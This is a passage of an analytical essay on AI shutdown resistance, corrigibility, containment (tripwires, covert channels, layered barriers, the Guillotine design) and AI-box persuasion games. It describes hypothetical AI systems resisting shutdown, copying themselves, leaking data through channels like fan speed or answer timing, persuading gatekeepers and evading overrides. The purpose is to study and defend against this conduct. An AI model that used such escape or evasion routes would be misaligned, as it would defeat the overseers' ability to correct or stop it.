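4. It therefore has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, unless doing so would cost it more chess than it saves.

The same steps would work for a robot that sorted letters. A chess-playing robot would also have reason to acquire more computers, which would let it play more and better chess, and to copy itself onto other machines, so that the copies could carry on if somebody unplugged the original. Omohundro predicted that it would break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

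Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" is that a few instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources.

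Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Its intelligence would not make it kind, and it could use almost any amount of computing power for this goal.

Even a modest goal might have no natural stopping point. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking.

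Bostrom thinks software may have less reason to protect itself than to protect its goals. A program that can copy itself loses little when somebody deletes one copy, as long as another system with the same goal keeps running. A laboratory that watches only for a program trying to save itself could therefore miss one that passes its goals to its successor.

### What the system would have to be like

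The argument applies only to a system that plans over a long period, cares about outcomes beyond its immediate task and knows something about its own situation. Many useful systems lack at least one of these traits.

An ordinary chess program looks many moves ahead in the game, but it has no information about its plug, so it can't act to keep itself plugged in. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a computer player whose only purpose is to win the game, and which would still have a reason to stay on while the game lasted. If its goal was limited to that one game, the reason would disappear when the game ended.

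Resisting shutdown is more worthwhile for a system when its task takes longer. Suppose a system can disable its off switch, but with a 2 per cent chance that somebody catches and stops it. If its task takes ten minutes and the chance of a shutdown in that time is 0.1 per cent, tampering lowers its chance of finishing from 99.9 to 98 per cent. If the task takes ten years and the chance of a shutdown is 50 per cent, tampering raises its chance of finishing from 50 to 98 per cent.

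In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later. Some designers hope to avoid the motive to do such things in a similar way, by building oracles, which only answer questions.

But companies have commercial reasons to build systems that meet all these conditions. An agent that can work for days on a large project is worth more than one that needs new instructions every ten minutes. To work that long, the agent needs a fair amount of information about the computers it works on.

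### Does a machine need a survival instinct?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that machines need not have a drive for self-preservation. People have one because evolution favoured ancestors who tried to stay alive, but he thinks a machine will have one only if somebody builds it in.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an unfinished task is enough to make a machine resist being switched off, even if it has no instinct to do so. The paper cites co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

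This is a good answer to the point about evolution, but LeCun could still say that the makers choose the task, and they might ask the robot to fetch coffee unless somebody switches it off. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since a drive is a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it. The disagreement is therefore about how hard it would be to counteract the drive to avoid being switched off, especially in a system that acquires its goals through training instead of from a programmer who writes them down.

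In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary business practice would catch such problems early. Organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will send it back for redesign long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

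Trying systems out in minor jobs seems likely to expose those that misbehave whenever they can. It's less reassuring about a system whose best policy depends on how much power it has. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates with people because that gets it the most digits. It might behave well for years, then turn on them as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them. Its good behaviour in minor jobs would not reveal this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might deceive its testers, but they treat deception as an engineering problem and also want safeguards, such as monitoring and fail-safes, that don't depend on the system's goals.

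### How many goals lead to resistance?

Bostrom infers that an agent is likely to pursue survival and resources because they would be useful to it. Gallow, a philosopher, objects to this inference. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it.

Gallow tests the thesis on a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, such as allowing a shutdown or preventing it, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more options, or a series of choices, he finds that the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. The bias towards preserving its desires could lead it to resist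 retraining. But he finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

Gallow's argument depends heavily on what counts as a random desire. His agent is equally likely to want to be on or off, but engineers train systems to complete tasks, which a system generally can't do while switched off. Trained goals would therefore probably favour staying on more than half the time, although they might also include more respect for people than random goals would. Gallow calls it a fair concern that training for a task makes some desires more likely than others, but he sets it aside.

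In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad points out that a system may have many goals, and that staying on could help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. He considers whether people could shut down a system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would ruin many of the system's other goals, so anyone trying to show that it would resist even then would have to explain why those goals don't matter enough to stop it from resisting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of Bostrom's thesis strong enough to support fears of AI systems disempowering humanity.

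Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to close this gap with mathematics. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any of the many sets of rewards that would have produced the right behaviour in training. Suppose one set makes shutting down the best choice. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to, a sufficiently patient agent will prefer to stay on. With nine such states, nine equally likely sets of rewards favour staying on for each one that favours shutting down.

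Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal the albino one either. He is surely right that training teaches more than what to do in specific situations. However, he acknowledges that models don't generalise perfectly, and he does not say in his reply how often they would fail to apply what they had learned to a shutdown.

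Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks it may predict little, though, because unless we know what an agent wants, we often can't say which of its options would give it more power. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits the earlier arithmetic about tampering with an off switch, where resistance is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to succeed. The argument is therefore stronger for a superintelligence than for the systems people have been able to test.

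Some existing models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but researchers disagree about whether this is early evidence of a dangerous motive or, as Thorstad suspects, largely the result of unclear instructions. There is a similar dispute about the agents that broke out of test environments in 2026.

### Building a system that accepts correction

Designers would like to remove the motive however common it turns out to be. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though rational agents have an incentive to resist by default. Thorstad lists their four requirements:

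- The system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

The last requirement is especially important for self-improvement, since a system could accept every correction itself and still build a successor that accepted none.

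A designer could reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. If the system expects to earn 10 points by carrying on and 5 by shutting down, it has an incentive to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15 points instead, it has an incentive to get the button pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes attempts to design a system that has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, but does have an incentive to keep the button working.

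Setting the reward at exactly 10 would make the system indifferent, but then a tiny advantage could decide what it does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a system that takes apart its own shutdown button because it has found a slightly better use for the materials and loses nothing by doing so. None of the proposals in *Corrigibility* demonstrably met all the requirements.

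The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Such an agent does as well as it can in whatever time it has, but does nothing to get more time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing almost at random between shorter and longer runs.

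Thorstad objects to how much the trained agent gives up. In his example, an agent can extend a run from two steps to five by moving onto a button, giving it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the trained agent chooses at random whether to press it, even if the longer run would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. A company might accept that loss if resistance to shutdown were a serious danger, but Thorstad doesn't think anyone has shown that it is.

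### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give the machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

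Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good and vetoes it only when it is bad, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Leaving the switch working is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

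Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e. That is 5 with an error rate of 0.1, and 2 with an error rate of 0.4, the same as acting at once. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

The robot's confidence matters too. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong by acting.

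| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain whether an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a human's approval, even if the human never makes mistakes, and it loses by waiting if the human might veto a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is the same.

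"The Off-Switch Game" doesn't treat a robot's resistance to being switched off as entirely a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone should not offer the child an off switch. Still, a system far more capable than its makers might judge all of them as unfit as the toddler to control the switch. It would also have less reason to defer to people as it learned more about what they want. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless.

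The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. The game belongs to a wider approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns what people want while trying to provide it. According to *Human Control* (2023), such a machine is guaranteed to follow shutdown instructions only in restricted circumstances.

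Thorstad is more hopeful, because a request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. His dog would rather eat something foul it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. A system that cared about human preferences might likewise prefer to keep running but still shut down when asked.

Carey shows that this depends on the robot being uncertain about the right things. A programming error might make the robot think the action is worth either +10 or +20. It is still uncertain and can still learn from a veto, but nothing it learns could make the action look bad, so it goes ahead.

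In Carey's example, there is a 10 per cent chance of an error like this, and a 50 per cent chance that the action is harmful. In the 5 per cent of cases where both are true, the machine goes ahead whatever the human orders and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so it would be better not to use the machine at all. Adding an option to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to take it.

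The theorem behind the off-switch game doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the machine has sound beliefs about what might be valuable. But people most need an off switch when something has already gone wrong, possibly with those beliefs.

Carey finds that a hard-wired override would help. If the machine has to shut down on command whatever it believes, the human can give orders that earn 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Such an override is a form of containment because it doesn't rely on the machine's goals being good. It also demands less of the engineers, who have to get one small module right instead of everything the machine might believe about value. However, when Carey lets the faulty machine avoid the situations in which the override works, it does, and the losses return. The engineers would therefore also have to prevent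 the machine from getting around the override.

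## Can a box be built that lets nothing out?

Carey's override works only if engineers can also stop the machine from bypassing it. Whether they can depends more on hardware, software and laboratory routine than on the machine's goals, so this problem is closer to ordinary computer security than most problems in this field are.

### What a container has to do

A year before their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues set out six requirements for a container in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016):

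- No unintended channels. Information enters and leaves only by the routes the testers chose.
- Trustworthy logs. The program cannot alter the record of what it did.
- Reliable checks and tripwires. The tests that halt a run when something goes wrong keep working even if the program would rather they didn't.
- Reproducibility. Testers who see something odd can run the same test again from the same starting point.
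- Secure reset. After a test, staff can return the machines to a known clean state, with nothing of the program left behind.
- Isolated tests. Nothing the program learns or stores in one test reaches the next.

Only the first requirement is mainly about the outside world. The other five protect what the testers know.

According to IEET's summary, Bostrom's book describes three kinds of tripwire: sensors around the box that detect escape attempts, regular tests that stop the project if the system's ability rises too fast, and monitors that check its internal processing for suspicious changes. Babcock and colleagues think engineers should begin with tripwires that don't require interpreting the system's thoughts, such as one that detects changes to the system's code. They would put tripwires where the system can't read them, because it might find a way around any it could study.

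They also worry that developers will ignore a tripwire that seems to give false alarms. For example, if a tripwire goes off wrongly in 1 per cent of runs, and the AI tries to get out once in 10,000 runs, staff will get about 100 false alarms for every real attempt.

*The AGI Containment Problem* points out that testing a program to find out whether it is safe to test may itself be unsafe. Because a team learns how capable a program is only by running it, the team could start with a stronger container than it expects to need and loosen the restrictions as results come in. If ability rises gradually, the results for one model also help the team prepare for the next, but they would be a poor guide if ability jumped suddenly.

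The later guidelines sort containers into three levels, mostly by how much they get in the way of research.

| Level | Burden on researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | Higher costs, but of the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware, independent supervision during runs, preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers |
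| Heavy | Severe limits on what the system can do | A few yes/no questions, a very inaccessible data centre, computation on encrypted data |

The encrypted computation in the last row would transform the program's calculations so that the intermediate steps are unreadable without a key. Light containment is unlikely to hold a superintelligence. It is meant partly for groups that don't think they are close to a human-level program and that need a system to stay contained until they notice their breakthrough.

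### Why an air gap is not enough

An air gap helps with only the first of the six requirements, because it doesn't change the logs, the tripwires or the reset. It meets that requirement only partly, because staff still have to carry programs in and results out, and a running computer affects its surroundings even without a network.

A boxed AI could send information out through a covert channel, which is a part of the system that nobody intended as a means of communication. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that controls the fan cooling its processor and uses it to send signals in Morse code. This matters only if somebody or something outside notices the signal and understands it.

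Engineers could apply Lampson's remedy to the fan by having staff, not the program, control its speed. They could apply it to response times by releasing every answer on a fixed schedule. Both measures are simple, but engineers can block only the channels they have thought of.

A metal enclosure can block radio signals, but according to IEET, Bostrom was concerned that such simple measures could have subtle weaknesses and give people a false sense of security.

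Software barriers have a worse record. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found critical ones, discovered within the previous two years, in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. The products were also a poor fit for AI, because a large AI system runs on many connected computers and uses graphics chips, whose controlling software needs unusually deep access to the machine. A box that doesn't leak may still be possible, but a laboratory can't simply buy a good one.

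### How much can a few answers carry?

Even if engineers can't find every channel, they can limit how much information passes through the official one. In slides on containment, Babcock describes the strictest policy as asking a small number of multiple-choice questions, reasoning that a few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A choice among four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 500 such answers carry at most 1,000 bits, enough to spell out about 200 letters. By comparison, one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained would take up about 110 billion bits, at 16 bits per parameter. Getting a copy out through the answers would take about 110 million sessions of 500 questions each.

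The limit holds only if the answers are the sole channel. Suppose the system can also choose how long to wait before each answer, and an observer can tell 16 different delays apart. Each delay then carries another 4 bits, raising the total from 1,000 bits to 3,000. Someone reading only the answers would miss the 2,000 bits carried by the delays. Releasing the answers on a fixed schedule brings the total back to 1,000. In the guidelines' version of heavy containment, the answers are also securely shuffled before release.

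Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that limiting the information leaked also limits the harm. He returns to Lampson's example of a customer whose confidential data might leak to the owner of the program she is using. If only a few bits can leak, a capable AI agent, unlike an ordinary program, may have reason to choose the most damaging ones. If the recipient is another such agent, both may already know which fact would be most useful, so they don't need to use any of the channel to agree on what to send. A single bit can reveal whether a patient has a particular diagnosis or whether a borrower is likely to default.

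On his account, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender doesn't choose its messages strategically, the two ends lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact without discussing it, or the channel is too narrow to carry even that fact. The last condition is easy to meet when harm requires a lot of information, as copying a whole model does, but when one bit is enough, almost the only way to meet it is to close the channel.

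Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and he describes some of the evidence that AI agents can set up hidden channels as preliminary. His argument also requires a recipient who is in on the scheme, but a boxed system may not need one to cause harm. If a laboratory asks whether a new design is safe to build, a false "yes", which is only one bit, could lead it to build something dangerous. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to think that a system can't smuggle itself out through its answers, but a much weaker reason to think the answers are harmless.

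### Would a perfect box be any use?

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal case, a leakproof virtual world inside a computer. AI systems could run there and design more capable successors while people outside watched and decided whether to let them out.

He concluded that a truly leakproof world of this kind is impossible, "or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting, the systems must have some effect on people. People must at least be able to observe them, and any observation lets information out.

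Chalmers seems right that every useful box lets something out, since a box that nobody ever looked into would be no more useful to its owners than a machine that was switched off. But it doesn't follow that whatever comes out is dangerous. His stronger claim is that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. That claim relies on the further premise that the superintelligence could work out what to show or tell people so that they released it.

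Because of that premise, he also wanted to control what goes in. He thought people should avoid talking to the systems or giving them texts about human beings, and should leave as few quirks as possible in the virtual world that might hint at its designers. He also suggested giving the world a simple physics and running the systems' minds separately from it. Systems that examined their bodies would not find their brains there, which would make it harder for them to improve themselves.

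Babcock and colleagues count a virtual environment with few clues about the outside as medium containment, and note that programs that learn to play video games are arguably in one already. Language models aren't, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Withholding information about the outside also conflicts with alignment, since a system meant to learn what people value needs information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them.

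Chalmers saw value in aiming for a box that lets nothing out, even though nobody could build one. He thought virtual worlds would work better for early systems than for a superintelligence, and that people could lower the barriers in stages, allowing limited communication first and access to the outside much later. If the systems turned out badly, people could leave them in isolation. He was reluctant to switch the simulation off, because this would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. But he saw nothing to stop people from slowing its clock.

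Yampolskiy's response, "Leakproofing the singularity", treats the amount of communication with the system as something a laboratory can choose, rather than asking for a box that lets nothing out. According to Babcock and colleagues, he proposed a classification of levels of communication by how much information they share, a protocol meant to prevent hidden messages, and a class of "safe questions". The levels range from free conversation with the system to a bare answer to a question chosen in advance. A laboratory can better judge which level to allow as it learns more about the system.

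Babcock, Yampolskiy and colleagues write that Yampolskiy's limits on communication would prevent even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous. In his original paper, Yampolskiy hoped this protocol would buy time for a permanent solution, but he also believed it was verifiably secure against leaks, even if the AI had a full description of it. Schroeder de Witt's single-bit example counts against the claim about operators, because a protocol that prevents hidden messages can still let a harmful answer through.

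### Adding layers

Since any one barrier may have a flaw, Babcock and colleagues recommend "defence in depth", which means using several barriers so that a failure in one doesn't open the whole container. They group the existing tools into five categories:

- physical isolation
- programming languages that restrict what code can do
- restrictions enforced by the operating system
- virtual machines
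- emulators that carry out a program's instructions one at a time under supervision

Tools in the same category tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so it is generally better to combine one from each category than to use five from the same one.

Suppose a laboratory contains an AI behind five layers of barriers, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000.

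Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the system has some ability that defeats every layer, such as persuading the one person authorised to open them all. With n layers, the chance of failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Layers | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance with a 5% common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
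| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% |

The second layer reduces the risk a lot, and the third reduces it a little. No number of layers can bring the risk below 5 per cent, so after the third, the laboratory would do much better to look for the weakness the layers share than to add another layer.

The number of attempts also matters. A system with a one in 100,000 chance of escaping on each attempt would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100,000 attempts. Layers make each attempt less likely to succeed, and tripwires limit the number of attempts. If a tripwire catches half of all failed attempts, and the staff stop the system for good when it does, the chance that the system ever gets out falls to about one in 50,000. Babcock and colleagues similarly argue, without giving numbers, that detection penalises failed attempts and prevents a system from building on its progress.

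*Catching Treacherous Turn* takes layering about as far as it can go, with more than 50 ideas for measures meant to be independent of one another. The paper rates the chance of containing a human-level AI as relatively high, but says the measures may not contain a superintelligence. It also says confinement will inevitably fail in the long run, and recommends running a powerful system only a limited number of times.

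Fifty containment measures have the same problem as five. They fail independently in the accidents their designers have in mind, such as a bug in one program or a careless employee. But a system much more capable than the designers could by itself cause them all to fail, and nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is. The 5 per cent figure above is only an illustration.

### Guillotine

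Most of these proposals combine tools built for other purposes. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) instead design the whole machine to contain a hostile AI. A hypervisor is software that runs other software as a guest and controls which hardware the guest can use. Guillotine would run the hypervisor and guest on separate processors, because on an ordinary computer they take turns on the same one, and traces of the hypervisor's activity can reach the guest.

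Some processor cores would run only the AI model and others only the hypervisor, each with its own memory. The model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one step at a time or cut its power. They could also prevent the model from adding new executable code, which is meant to stop it from improving itself while it runs.

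The model would reach everything else through "ports". To use a network, a disk or even the graphics chips that do most of its calculations, it would write a request to a shared area of memory. The hypervisor would examine the request, carry it out if it seemed reasonable and return the result. The testers would then have a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs, stored where the model can't reach it, which is very close to the second of the six requirements.

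On top of the hardware and software comes the data centre. Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model uses its approved ports.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts the ports or keeps more detailed logs.
3. Severed: the model can use no ports, but stays powered so that staff can examine it.
4. Offline: all the cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables.
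5. Decapitation: the switches damage the cables, so that somebody has to replace them by hand.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

The software can move the model to a stricter level but never to a looser one. Seven administrators share the remaining control, with five votes needed to loosen restrictions and three to tighten them. A system would have to win over five administrators to get its restrictions loosened or to prevent the others from tightening them. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically. In Hogan's novel, Krantz had a similar arrangement for Janus that used missiles.

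Mickens and colleagues propose a law requiring dangerous models to run on Guillotine machines, with in-person inspections like those that verify nuclear treaties. The machines would identify themselves to any computer they contacted and would refuse to connect to one another, so that models couldn't cooperate to improve themselves.

The design answers several of the earlier worries. It removes a whole class of covert channels by separating the hardware, and no single administrator can open the box. But the 2025 paper is a proposal. It reports no prototype or tests, and the chips the design requires would have to be designed and manufactured. Every request to a graphics chip would go through the hypervisor, so speed could be a serious problem, and the paper includes no speed measurements. Mickens and colleagues also want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct. Other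 teams have produced such proofs for small systems, with a great deal of labour, but a proof of the software would not cover the administrators.

The largest gap in Guillotine is the component that detects when the model is misbehaving, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. They mention some existing techniques it might use, such as screening outputs or monitoring the model's internal calculations, and say that the best choice will depend on the model. The rest of Guillotine responds only when the detector or the administrators decide that something is wrong. If a model did something harmful through an approved port and the detector didn't flag it, the model would stay at level one.

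Guillotine also covers only a model that has finished training and is in use. It would stop such a model from rewriting its own code but would not, by itself, stop it from writing code for its successor, because the company would want that code and it would leave through an approved port.

### Who would accept the cost?

Babcock and colleagues expect heavy containment to be "out of bounds" for a team in a competitive race, because a team that used it would fall behind. They think responsible teams have a good chance of accepting medium containment, which keeps costs within the same order of magnitude.

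Even that may be optimistic. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they put the leading company's advantage over its rivals at zero to two months. If the lead is two months, a container that slows research by a fifth would use it up in ten months. One that halves the speed, which still counts as medium, would use it up in four months, and one that slows work tenfold would do so in a little over two. These figures assume that the rivals take no similar precautions, which is what a company in a race has to worry about.

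People inside the laboratory also face pressure to loosen containment. According to IEET, Bostrom expected that developers would grow impatient with tripwires that kept interrupting them, and that some sponsors would not tolerate a system whose box made it less useful. Babcock and colleagues worry that a container will work with researchers' tools only up to a point, and that somebody will then disable an essential part to get on with the job. They therefore want container builders to work with AI researchers from the start. A somewhat weaker box may be safer than a strong one if people are less likely to bypass it.

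A laboratory could limit the delays from heavy containment by using it only briefly. Two weeks of strict tests for each new model would delay a yearly release by about 4 per cent, and the tests would take place when the staff know least about the model. But the staff would see only what the model does during those two weeks, and the tests would take up a larger share of the schedule at a company that releases models more often.

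The alternative is to make rivals bear the cost too. Mickens and colleagues suggest combining a legal requirement with a "safe harbour", a rule that reduces a company's liability for harm if it followed the best practices. This would give a company a reason to pay for a container even if it doubted its own model was dangerous. But a competitor in a country without such rules could go on using a firewall.

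## Is a system that may only answer questions safe?

People still read an AI's output, however well engineers seal its container. Engineers can limit how many bits those readers receive, but they cannot control what the readers do in response. This matters most for an oracle, an AI that may only answer questions, because it can affect the world only through its readers.

### The AI-box experiments

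In 2002, Yudkowsky argued with people who wanted to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. He replied that an AI smarter than people would convince them. They said they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI himself.

Two people type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by rejecting a good argument. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

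Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both released him. He later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites his record of three wins in five games as evidence that even a human can talk his way out of a box.

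Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player, later won three games as the AI and lost three. In two of the games Tuxedage lost, the gatekeepers paid $300 to play. Beforehand, one gatekeeper put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2 per cent and the other at less than 1 per cent, while Tuxedage predicted 90 and 85 per cent. After winning, both gatekeepers thought Tuxedage would beat an average person at least 80 per cent of the time.

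These games are good evidence against the claim that nobody who has resolved to say no could change their mind because of a text conversation. A single honest loss refutes it, especially as the AI players were only human. But the games are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

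Yudkowsky at first accepted only gatekeepers who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. Later he accepted people who offered him thousands of dollars. The gatekeepers were therefore not a random sample. The one who released him in a high-stakes game said afterwards that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and was curious about the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason to win. Yudkowsky's two later losses are consistent with that doubt, although two games could easily go the same way by chance.

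Games that the gatekeeper wins easily may also go unreported. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a player who thought losing was impossible but gave in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. In the comments, other people mention winning as gatekeepers, and one wonders how many such wins go unreported. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together won six of eleven games as the AI. If gatekeepers had won another twenty unreported games, the AI players' success rate would fall from 55 to 19 per cent.

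Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy was that people who knew what had persuaded a gatekeeper would say that it wouldn't have worked on them. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper was persuaded, got bored or wanted to draw attention to AI risk. For one of Tuxedage's games, another gatekeeper read the log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, which helps a little. Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

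The game differs from a real laboratory in ways that could make release more or less likely. A player knows that no dangerous machine will get out, and so has very little to lose by giving in. But a real gatekeeper might have to hold out for years against something far more capable than Yudkowsky. The rules also make one gatekeeper decide alone and forbid consulting friends, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant that somebody might try.

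A gatekeeper can also win the game and still fail to contain the AI. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player did not get out but obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and got nanobots released into the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules the gatekeeper won, but a real system with all of that would hardly need to be let out.

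### How persuasive are current models?

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion much more carefully, though not on gatekeepers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

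The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
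| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI models in the same experiment, while the others use an average across experiments. Coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten the debaters, but it produced no statistically significant improvement in their results. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

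Shifting someone's view on a policy question by a few points is much less than persuading an engineer to break a rule. The participants had no duty to resist, and no one had warned them that their partner might be dangerous. Those most like a gatekeeper were the ones who initially opposed the position. Of these, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

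People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. A laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on a reader's sense that a system is honest.

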